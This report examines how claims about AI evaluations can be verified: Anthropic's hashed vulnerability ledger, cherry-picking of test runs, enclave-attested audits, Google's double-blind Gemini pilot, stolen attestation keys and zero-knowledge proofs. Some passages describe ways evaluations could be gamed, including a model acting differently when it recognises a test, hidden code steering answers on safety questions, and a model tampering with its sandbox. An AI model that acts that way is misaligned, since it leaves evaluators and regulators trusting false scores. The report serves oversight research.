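The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. That figure doesn't apply to the other 31,590 candidates, which may be more or less likely to be real flaws than the ones Anthropic sent for review first. The confirmed candidates also include flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

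Of the 5,087 reported findings, 1,862 went through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers with a warning that they might include false positives, so the reported findings are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed ones. Anthropic also says that it and the firms have confirmed many flaws they lack the capacity to report.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) lists 5,087 ledger entries marked disclosed, 217 fixed, 419 withdrawn and 1,654 duplicates. These add up to 7,377, 28 more than the whole ledger, so some categories must overlap. The fixed entries are probably also counted as disclosed, which would leave 189 entries for findings that Anthropic had not yet reported, close to the 191 in the August edition.

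Three of the dashboard's totals, including the number of reported findings, fell between October and November. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many reports that turned out to duplicate its other findings, and some that it had withdrawn. The October total of reported findings was therefore inflated, and readers could not have detected this from the hashes.

### When a hash became public

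In the first edition of the dashboard, Anthropic (2026) wrote that a finding's "existence and commitment date can be proved without revealing its content". In the November edition, Anthropic omits that sentence and explains that the commitment date comes from its own records. The date can be earlier than the day anyone computed the hash or first listed it.

The newer wording is the accurate one. A hash contains no date, so the best evidence of its age is the earliest copy that somebody outside Anthropic has kept. If an entry dated 1 June first appeared at the end of August, outsiders can confirm only that it existed by then.

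Gaps that long seem to have occurred. In an earlier text, *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic promised to publish each hash "immediately" once an outside firm had validated the finding. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that the ledger had not changed from its launch in May until a bulk update in late August. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, and has followed the project since April. He also noticed that the ledger's dates for when entries were opened didn't match the days their details appeared.

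The dates matter most when two parties find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 opened findings that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone could suspect that Anthropic's model found such a flaw by reading the public patch. An outsider's copy of the hash from before the patch would rule this out, but a date from Anthropic's own records wouldn't.

Outsiders have kept some records of the list, which vary in usefulness. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, mentioned on 23 May that it had 1,611 entries. His message is good independent evidence of the list's size that day, but it contains no hashes, so it can't be used to date any particular finding.

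A saved copy of the dashboard's main page is weak evidence because the page abbreviates each hash to 12 digits. A laptop can quickly make the roughly 20 million attempts needed to find two different texts whose hashes share the same first 12 digits. An archivist should therefore save the full ledger, which Anthropic also publishes as a data file. Comparing copies saved at different times would also show whether Anthropic has kept its promise never to remove a hash.

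Each edition also includes a single checksum for the machine-readable record behind the dashboard's figures. With very little effort, Anthropic could register that checksum and the hash of the full ledger in a transparency log, which would give both an independent date.

### Whether the flaws are real

A correctly dated hash can still belong to a mistaken report. It also doesn't show that an AI model found the flaw, because someone could hash a human researcher's report in the same way. The evidence that the flaws are real comes from the firms and the maintainers.

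The maintainers' patches are stronger evidence than the firms' reviews, because maintainers don't work for Anthropic and anyone can inspect the patches they release. Anthropic hires the firms, and until recently it did some of the checking itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reported in May that independent firms "and partly Anthropic itself" had reviewed the findings. Anthropic agrees that patches are a more reliable measure than its confirmation rate, but notes that they take a long time to arrive. The 629 patches are therefore a conservative count of the real flaws among those reported, and the eventual number is likely to be much higher.

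Garrity pointed out that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger had only 202 marked as fixed. By November the gap had grown, with 629 on the dashboard and 217 in the ledger. One possible reason is that Anthropic waits after a patch before it opens an entry, so that users have time to install the fix, but the dashboard doesn't reconcile the two numbers.

He also doubts the confirmation rate, which was 91.4% when he wrote. He cites Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, who received five findings from Mythos. Three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. One project's results are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands of reviews, but a maintainer may judge a finding more harshly than a hired reviewer would.

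The severity ratings have a similar problem. Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic's original claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. By November the comparison covered 1,868 findings, and the firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude for 88.0%. But Garrity found that, of the findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated by late August, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it makes its assessment.

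Outsiders also can't choose which entries open. A patch or a deadline normally triggers the opening, and Anthropic decides on exceptions. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten entries still closed after 90 days. Anthropic's policy allowed extensions, and keeping an unpatched flaw secret for longer may well be responsible. But a reader can't tell an entry closed to protect users from one closed because the finding was embarrassing. The opened entries also aren't a fair sample of the rest, because entries for flaws that maintainers can reproduce and fix open sooner.

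### Testing many times and reporting the best

Anthropic's figures show that a result can depend heavily on which cases are counted. According to The Decoder, reviewers in May had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them. In the November comparison, the equivalent share is 96% (1,373 of 1,430). The models may have improved, but much of the difference probably comes from selection. The November comparison includes only findings that reached the ledger, as Anthropic states beside the chart. Because Anthropic prioritises serious flaws for reporting, findings that reviewers had dismissed or downgraded were less likely to be there.

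Bruce Schneier and David Lie raised the same concern about the April announcement in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security. They called the announcement "a highlight reel" and asked how often the model had flagged sound code as vulnerable. Part of the answer has since appeared on the dashboard, which implies that the firms rejected 367 of the candidates they reviewed. The ledger can't show the rest, because Anthropic hashes only findings that it has reported or plans to report, and there is no public record of the failures among the other candidates.

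Selective reporting is an older problem in AI evaluation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. A few large developers could test several private variants of a model there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper, but choosing the best of several scores inflates the result whatever the developer's motive. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best one scores on average about two standard deviations above its true level.

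An evaluator who wants a low score can use the same effect. Suppose Alder's model would answer 71.4% of all possible questions correctly, which is above the danger mark of 70.0%. If Brook tests it on 1,000 random questions, the standard deviation of the score is:

√(0.714 × 0.286 / 1000) ≈ 0.014

This is 1.4 percentage points, so a single test has about a 16% chance of falling below the mark. If Brook runs *n* tests, each with fresh questions, the chance that at least one falls below the mark is:

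1 − (1 − 0.16)*ⁿ*

That comes to about 40% for three tests and 99% for 27. Brook can then accurately report the lowest score. It could even commit to each of the 27 results on the day of its test and open only the lowest.

### Registering every run

The remedy is for Brook to register each run in a public log before it starts, listing the model version, the test and the planned number of questions. When the run ends, Brook would add a commitment to the result. Every entry would need an outcome, even if Brook broke off the run, because otherwise Brook could hide a bad result by stopping the test early. A reader of the public version could then see that Brook had run 27 tests and reported one, without learning the other scores.

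A leaderboard can keep the second record that this needs, because every private variant passes through its servers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that leaderboards limit the number of private variants and forbid developers to retract scores. When a developer tests its own model on its own computers, no outside party is there to record the tests.

Medicine has used this method for two decades. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, because drug companies had been publishing favourable trials and withholding the others. Registration let people see which results were missing, but it didn't make everyone publish them. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) studied 4,209 trials whose results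 US law required to be reported. Results were reported within the one-year deadline for about 41% of the trials, and by the time of the study for 64%.

To register every run, Anthropic would have to hash each candidate finding as soon as a model produces it, before anyone has judged it. It could combine each day's hashes in a hash tree and publish only the root. Outsiders could then check the false-alarm rate by picking some of the rejected candidates at random for Anthropic to open. Rejected candidates should be safer to publish than confirmed flaws, since attackers can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. But reviewers sometimes reject a real flaw, so Anthropic would need a second opinion on each candidate before opening it.

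## Attestable Audits: test results signed by the hardware that ran them

A hash or a signature on Brook's report shows that the text hasn't changed, but not that Brook ran the test, or ran it on the model that Alder sells. An enclave can provide evidence of both. It is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read, and it can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for testing AI models inside enclaves and a small prototype built at the University of Cambridge. In this design, Alder shows its weights to nobody and Brook shows its questions only to the regulator, but the public can still check which model got which score.

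### How an enclave identifies its software

The owner of a rented computer can read everything on it, and can also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclaves guard against both. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. To keep the data private, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key that exists only while the enclave runs.

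The enclave identifies the software by measuring it, which means hashing each layer as it loads, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control, so changing any layer changes the measurements. The signed measurements form the attestation. Engineers call this process remote attestation because the person checking doesn't need access to the machine.

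Before Brook sends any questions, it checks that:

- the signature leads back, through a chain of certificates, to the manufacturer
- the measurements match the software that Brook expects
- the attestation includes a random number that Brook has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one

The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Brook encrypts its questions with that key, so the operator can't read them by diverting them to another machine.

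The Cambridge prototype used Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon's cloud company, AWS. According to Anjuna's *AWS Nitro Cryptographic Attestation*, a Nitro attestation has separate hashes for the whole software image, the operating system's core and startup files, and the application. AWS publishes the root certificate that outsiders need to check the signature. An operator can start an enclave in debug mode, which exposes its console output. AWS then replaces the hashes with zeros, so anyone who compares them with the expected values will notice.

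### Reproducible builds

A matching hash is useful only if Brook knows which software it stands for. Building a program twice from the same source code often produces slightly different files, for example because the build tools insert the time. A reproducible build eliminates these differences, so anyone who builds the published source gets the same file and hash. Brook can build the source and compare the hashes itself, or leave this to someone it trusts. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

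Somebody still has to read the source code, because an enclave can produce a valid attestation for a program that copies all its data to the operator. Trask and colleagues give the example of a remote login service left switched on, which an administrator could use to change the program after the enclave had signed the measurements.

Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the chip's microcode, because the manufacturer keeps their source code secret. But every customer gets the same versions, so an operator can't tailor them to one victim.

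### Preparing a smaller model

Schnabl and colleagues divide their design into three protocols. In each, a new enclave first creates a key pair and publishes an attestation containing the public key. The other parties check the attestation and use that key to protect what they send, much as Brook wrapped keys for its named recipients.

| Protocol | Encrypted and sent to the enclave | Hashed in the enclave | Outcome |
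|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Alder's full model | The full model and the smaller one | The log receives an attestation that links the two models |
| Audit | The smaller model, Brook's test code and questions | The model; the code and questions together | The log receives the score and an attestation |
| Serve users | Alder's model, the user's prompt | The model | The user receives the answer and an attestation |

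The Prepare protocol shrinks large models for enclaves with too little memory to hold them. An enclave quantizes Alder's model, storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with eight billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The enclave hashes both versions, signs the two hashes together, publishes this attestation in a transparency log, and returns the smaller model to Alder in encrypted form. Anyone can verify that the smaller model came from the full one without seeing either.

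Schnabl and colleagues want developers to be able to sell the full model and offer the audit of the smaller one as a valid approximation. But the attestation proves only where the smaller model came from, and quantization can make a model less capable. This is a serious weakness when the audit tests for dangerous abilities. If Alder's full model would score 71.4% on Brook's test and the smaller one scores 69%, the audit would wrongly place the full model below the danger mark.

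### Running the audit

Brook and the regulator first agree on the test code and the questions. Alder then sends its model to a fresh enclave, and Brook sends the code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops hidden code in either party's files from tampering with the measurements. The enclave outputs only one overall result, which leaves little room to smuggle out weights or questions. It hashes the model, hashes the test code and questions together, publishes the result with an attestation, and shuts down.

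The paper is inconsistent about what this attestation covers. The text describes a signature that binds the result to the two hashes, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the result separately. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, someone could change a score of 71.4 to 61.4 on its way to the log without invalidating the signature. Adding the result to the signed values would fix this.

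The hashes also have no salt. The risk is small because nobody can guess a model's weights or a large set of private questions, but anyone who obtains a leaked copy of Brook's code and questions can use the public hash to confirm that the copy is genuine.

### Linking an answer to an audited model

Chatbot users normally can't tell which model is answering, so Alder could have one model audited and sell another. To prevent this, the third protocol runs the product in an enclave. The enclave downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own attestations. When Alder loads a model, the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the earlier attestations. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with an attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

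Suppose a user asks Alder's model why a laboratory experiment failed. The user checks the signature on the reply, finds the model's hash in the log, and sees that the model with that hash scored 61.4% on a test that is also identified by its hash. If Alder serves the full model, the user also needs the attestation from the Prepare protocol, which links the full model to the one that Brook tested. None of these checks reveals the weights or the test questions.

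If the answer is dangerous, the user can show the regulator the attestation as evidence that the answer came from a model with a reassuring score. Each session starts with empty memory, so nothing from one user's conversation can reach the next user. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users could still try to extract the model through their prompts.

Serving users this way is a much larger commitment for Alder than the audit, because every answer has to be produced in an enclave, while an audit needs one for only a few hours or days.

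### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, to 4 bits. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). The enclave ran on ordinary processor cores, without a GPU, the chip that usually runs AI models. For comparison, the researchers also ran the 4-bit model without an enclave and the 16-bit model on a GPU. They measured speed in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces.

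| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave made the model only about 10% slower. The price per token more than doubled mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine.

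In the table, the enclave is about 48 times as expensive as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper's introduction and conclusion give the figure as 21.7, but that matches the ratio between an ordinary processor without an enclave and the GPU (2.61 / 0.12), which is how the paper's discussion of trade-offs uses it. Doing without a GPU therefore multiplies the cost by about 21.7, and adding the enclave multiplies it by a further 2.2.

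These costs are still low for a small model. If Alder's model were this size and gave 500-token answers to Brook's 1,000 questions, the enclave would take about three days and cost $29, while the GPU would take 41 minutes and cost 60 cents. The enclave's speed of 1.84 tokens a second would be too slow for a commercial chatbot.

The same 4-bit model did about as well outside the enclave, so the enclave didn't cause the gap in accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and to differences in how much text the model could take in at once. The gap may also be smaller than it looks. The enclave's score rises to 57.4% when unparseable answers are excluded, and the text also gives an unexplained second figure of 54.6% for the GPU. If the GPU's 58.9% also excludes unparseable answers, the like-for-like difference is between 1.5 and 3.2 percentage points.

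### Enclaves on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues predicted that a GPU with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports later measurements of below 7% for a Llama model with eight billion weights, the size used in the prototype, and near zero for one with 70 billion.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of a model with 229 billion weights on Nvidia's B200 chips with the protection on and off. The protection reduced speed by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Standard software not adapted to the enclave lost 30 to 40% of its speed in some configurations. The delays come mostly from encrypted communication between chips, while the calculations themselves run at almost full speed.

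These results also remove a limitation that the Cambridge team reported in 2025, that GPU enclaves couldn't span several GPUs. But Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. They also used a single machine, and Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters.

Other measurements make it less certain how much the protection slows a system that serves many users. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of speed on an older chip, but the larger of two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) confirms that calculations on the newer chips lose almost no speed, but describes the figures for complete systems as "not settled at all".

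### What readers still have to trust

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is hard to subvert because the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude. In the Cambridge prototype, AWS plays both roles, so readers have to trust one company not to cheat. With a GPU enclave, readers have to trust Nvidia as well as the maker of the main processor.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. This makes the score more trustworthy, but it also puts the confidential weights and questions at greater risk, since a flaw in any one enclave could expose them. Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on trusted hardware, but *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) says they take a prohibitive amount of computation and lists Attestable Audits among the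 alternatives that need less.

An attestation can be valid even if the test is flawed. For example, Brook's code could return 61.4% for every model, or its answer key could be full of mistakes. The regulator can look for such faults because it has the code and the questions, but the public has only their hash and has to rely on the regulator to check carefully.

The log may also be missing some results. The three runs of the 4-bit model without a GPU scored between 48.6% and 52.6%, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model picks its words. Alder could exploit that randomness if it could repeat the audit and suppress the scores it disliked. The enclave sends its result through a network that somebody else controls, and the researchers' analysis excludes attacks that only block messages. Registering every run before it starts would also help with this problem.

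A model can also behave differently when it is being tested. The attestation stops Alder from swapping models, but the same weights can produce cautious answers to questions that look like a test and riskier answers to ordinary users. Keeping the questions secret prevents Alder from training on them, but a model may still recognise a test by its style.

### Stolen attestation keys

An attestation can't be trusted if someone else has the key that signs it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack that extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes a forged attestation with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also undermines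 attestations from Nvidia's GPUs, because these rely on the main processor's enclave. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so the risk depends on who hosts it. At a large cloud company, the attacker would have to be an insider or an intruder. If Alder ran the audit in its own data centre, Alder would control the hardware, and it has the most to gain from a false score.

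*TEE.fail* (2025) reports Intel's reply that physical attacks of this kind remain outside the scope of its protection. AMD took the same position and, according to The Hacker News, had no plans to provide mitigations. But AMD has sometimes gone further than its stated scope requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates against a different attack that also needs physical access.

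Schnabl and colleagues say their design should withstand attackers with physical access to the hardware, and they name Intel's and AMD's enclaves as suitable alternatives to Nitro. But Intel and AMD promise less protection against physical attacks than the design requires. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware also reported a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestations using only software, without physical access.

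An operator with a stolen signing key can make an unprotected computer pass for an enclave. Brook would then send its questions to a machine that the operator can read, and the operator could sign any score. The theft wouldn't expose questions from earlier audits, because Brook encrypted each audit's questions with a separate key that the enclave created for that audit alone.

Old scores are harder to judge. The random number that Brook sent doesn't help later readers, because they can't tell when Brook chose it. Someone who steals the hardware's signing key can backdate an attestation but not its log receipt, as with Brook's own key. Bicakci adds a timestamp from an outside authority to each attested result. A date before an attack was published makes forgery less likely but doesn't rule it out, because someone may have been using the attack in secret long before then.

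When a firmware update fixes a flaw, readers can reject attestations from older versions. According to the forum post, no firmware update can fix the weakness in Intel's chips that TEE.fail exploits. The surest remedy is to repeat the audit. If Alder and Brook have kept their files, they can load them into a newer enclave, show that the hashes match those in the log, and check whether the new score is about the same.

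### Evaluation services that don't sign their results

Large commercial evaluation services don't yet offer this kind of evidence. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation for AWS Bedrock, OpenAI's Evals and Google's Vertex AI as of 22 May. All three let customers test models and receive reports, but none cryptographically signs the results. If a customer forwards a report to a regulator, the regulator has no signature to check that the scores came from the service. OpenAI was due to shut Evals down on 30 November.

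Ansari also found that none of these companies, nor Anthropic, lets customers of its standard AI service request answers from an enclave, or attaches a certificate to each answer like the one in the Cambridge design. AWS and Google sell enclaves in which customers can run their own software, so Ansari attributes the lack of enclave-run answers to product decisions rather than missing technology.

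Ansari is more pessimistic about attested evaluation results and places them in a category that needs roughly five to ten years of research. That seems too long, because the Cambridge prototype ran on a commercial product in 2025 and Google has since let outsiders test a Gemini model in an enclave. Ordinary signatures on the results files would be easier still, but a regulator would then have to trust that the service ran the test correctly.

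## The double-blind test of a Gemini model

The Cambridge prototype protected no real secrets, because its model and test questions were already public. On 27 August 2026 Google announced a trial in which outside testers put private questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model whose weights Google keeps secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call the test double-blind because the testers couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. Trask and colleagues give the technical details in a paper that the announcement links to.

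Two organisations tested the model in turn. The first was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is mainly a think tank but planned a few pilot audits. AVERI took its questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

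PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the tests. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes PySyft as the core of a wider toolkit that can combine enclaves with other privacy methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs.

### Keeping the questions from the developer

A developer that receives an evaluator's questions on its servers can promise not to keep them, but it might still keep them by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. The evaluator could avoid the risk by running the model on its own computers, but developers almost never hand over the weights of a leading model.

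AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. If AVERI had sent them through Google's ordinary service, they would have lost their main value after one use. An enclave that keeps the prompts secret lets AVERI reuse them on the next model.

*AITE*, a programme that the US standards agency NIST started in July 2026, also aims to prevent contamination. It offers voluntary testing of models on hidden data in a closed environment, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

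### From a mock model to a result

Suppose Alder and Brook use the same procedure:

1. Alder prepares its weights and the code that runs them. Brook prepares its questions and the code that puts them to the model.
2. One of them rents a machine with a GPU enclave and starts it. The host can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Each asks the enclave for an attestation and checks that it is running the expected software.
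4. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its secret. Brook's mock questions might have the right format but ask about baking bread. Alder can use them to test its code, and the two can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Each sends its real files and code to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
6. Each reviews the other's code, some of which may stay hidden, and approves the test. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
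7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to the recipients they chose.

The pilot's enclave was a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff evaluate them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. Hiding the responses matters because they often reveal the prompts.

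AVERI's staff judged the responses outside the enclave, so no attestation can cover their judgements. In the Cambridge design, the enclave calculates the score, so attestation can cover the calculation. Human graders may understand a response better than a program does, but readers have to trust the graders.

### Choosing who receives the result

When Alder and Brook submit their code, they decide whether one or both of them will receive the result. This choice controls only the first delivery. Once owners release data, they can't control how others use or share it, which OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* calls the copy problem.

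If Brook alone receives the responses, Alder can't dispute the grades. If Brook reported that 3% of the answers were dangerous, Alder would want to read those answers to check the claim and fix the model, but they would reveal much of the test. Brook could show Alder a few of them and retire the matching questions.

The regulator isn't one of the two parties, so Brook would have to pass the result on. Alternatively, Alder and Brook could approve code that encrypts the responses with the regulator's public key before they leave the enclave. The regulator would then get the model's actual responses, and Brook couldn't edit them first.

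### Approving code that stays partly hidden

Before uploading its questions, Brook needs to know that Alder's code won't send them to Alder. Brook would normally check this by reading the code, but the code that runs a model can contain trade secrets, such as an unusual way of connecting the model's layers.

Trask and colleagues propose hiding the sensitive lines and restricting what those lines can do. Any program for running a model consists of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying large tables of numbers. Open-source libraries supply these operations, so only the way Alder combines them is secret.

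Suppose Alder's program has 400 lines and Alder hides 30. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an approved list. The list includes addition and multiplication but nothing that can open a network connection or write data where it might leave the enclave. Brook reads the other 370 lines and receives an attestation that the hidden ones call only approved functions. Brook doesn't learn Alder's method but knows that the hidden lines can't send its questions anywhere.

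Brook can hide parts of its own code in the same way, but its list of functions must be stricter. Brook receives the result, so its hidden code could leak Alder's weights without a network by copying them into the result. Trask and colleagues therefore require that the functions on Brook's list can't reveal the model either. This is hard to guarantee by checking each function separately, because ordinary arithmetic is enough to copy a number. A strict limit on the size and format of the result would make such copying much harder.

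The list also can't show that the hidden code doesn't alter the model's answers. Thirty lines of arithmetic could detect questions that look like a safety test and steer the model towards a refusal, which would make Brook's score wrong even though its questions stayed secret.

In the Gemini pilot, the partners couldn't apply the method to all of Google's code. The model relies on Google's own versions of some operations, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that the rest called only listed functions, and it knowingly accepted this. Google connected its model server through a channel that works only between programs on the same machine. That keeps normal traffic off the network, but it doesn't by itself stop a program from opening another connection.

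### Google's several roles

Trask and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses, which involve Google's enclave product, Confidential Space. Google publishes the source code of the product's operating system and the hashes that users should expect, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce it. AVERI could check that the enclave was running a system Google had published, but couldn't rebuild that system from the source to confirm the hash. The second weakness is that Google's own services sign and verify the attestation.

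The argument that breaking an enclave takes collusion between a cloud company and a chip manufacturer is strongest when the cloud company has no interest in the test. In the pilot, Google owned the model, the machine and the service that verified the machine, and AVERI wanted to keep its questions from Google. Google's staff could also, in principle, get the physical access that an attack like TEE.fail requires.

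Google would still have had to sabotage its own security product to read a few prompts, and getting caught would have harmed it far more than a good score would have helped. Accidental leaks are a more realistic danger, and the enclave protects well against those. The incentive to cheat would be stronger in a test whose result could block the release of a major model, and a cloud company independent of the developer would be a better host for such a test.

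Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models for hacking skill. They write that if a model tampered with its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the enclave would have to keep measuring its software while the model runs, because a measurement taken only at loading wouldn't catch later tampering.

### The 2024 trial

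OpenMined had tried a similar procedure two years earlier with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as a small test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out. The test used public material in place of secrets.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with secret weights |
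| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts, then Singapore's private prompts |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Main processor | AMD | Intel |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| Code | Open to both sides | Partly closed to the evaluator |
| Who received the result | The researcher who started the test | The evaluator |

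The main advance in 2026 was that two organisations trusted the system with things they wanted to protect. Google's security and legal staff had to approve uploading a commercial model's weights, and MLCommons had to risk exposing prompts it had held in reserve. The claim to be first is narrower than the announcement's title suggests, because MLCommons had already used Confidential Space to evaluate encrypted medical imaging models.

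"Frontier-class" is also a generous description of the model. Flash-Lite models are small and cheap, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the first version to June 2025. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) reported results for a newer model in March 2026, five months before Google announced the pilot. The weights were still secret, but losing them would have hurt Google much less than losing those of its best model.

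The earlier trial was better in one respect, because the companies that verified the attestation had no part in the test. It also let both sides read all the code, which was easy because GPT-2's design is public.

Neither trial suggests computing power is the main obstacle. In 2024 the participants needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test, even with everyone on the same call. The machines accounted for only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck. They would like to give users something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection, an idea also raised in the 2024 call.

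### What AVERI could check and what the public can

AVERI could check the attestation before it released its prompts and read every response afterwards, but the public has only the participants' accounts. The paper, Google's announcement and OpenMined's post don't include any scores or the number of prompts the testers used. The paper also gives the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

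None of these accounts includes the attestation, a hash of the weights or a commitment to the prompts, so an outsider has nothing to verify. All 30 of the paper's authors belong to participating organisations, and half list Google as an affiliation. OpenMined also names Google among its early funders. AVERI is more financially independent. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists charities, investors, an AI insurance company and individual employees of AI companies among AVERI's backers, but not Google itself.

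The pilot's purpose was to show that both sides could keep their secrets, so this limitation doesn't make it a failure. The test may convince the people who ran it, but everyone else has to take their word for the result. The Cambridge design instead gives the public a score and an attestation to check.

AVERI and Google could combine the two without revealing any more secrets. Before the test, AVERI would publish a salted commitment to its prompts. The enclave would then sign a statement containing that commitment and salted hashes of the weights and the responses. AVERI would register the statement in a transparency log and, after grading, add a commitment to each grade. A reviewer could later open some entries at random and judge whether AVERI had graded them fairly.

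Even then, readers would need to interpret a published score carefully. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that AILuminate uses single, artificial prompts and doesn't test longer conversations. A good grade means a model appears to carry no more risk than a set of reference models, which may themselves carry a lot of risk.

The hash of the weights also wouldn't show that Google sells the same model. AVERI could get some evidence of this by sending a few hundred harmless public prompts to both the enclave and Google's paid service, with the randomness in how the model picks its words turned off. Two copies of the same model should then nearly always give the same answers. A substitute that behaved differently only on dangerous questions would still pass this test.

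## Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation scores

Unlike an enclave's attestation, which is only as trustworthy as the chip that signed it, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on any particular chip. Alder could run Brook's test on its own computers and publish the score with a proof that anyone can check on an ordinary processor. If the check succeeds, the reader knows that the model Alder committed to earned that score, and learns nothing else about its weights.

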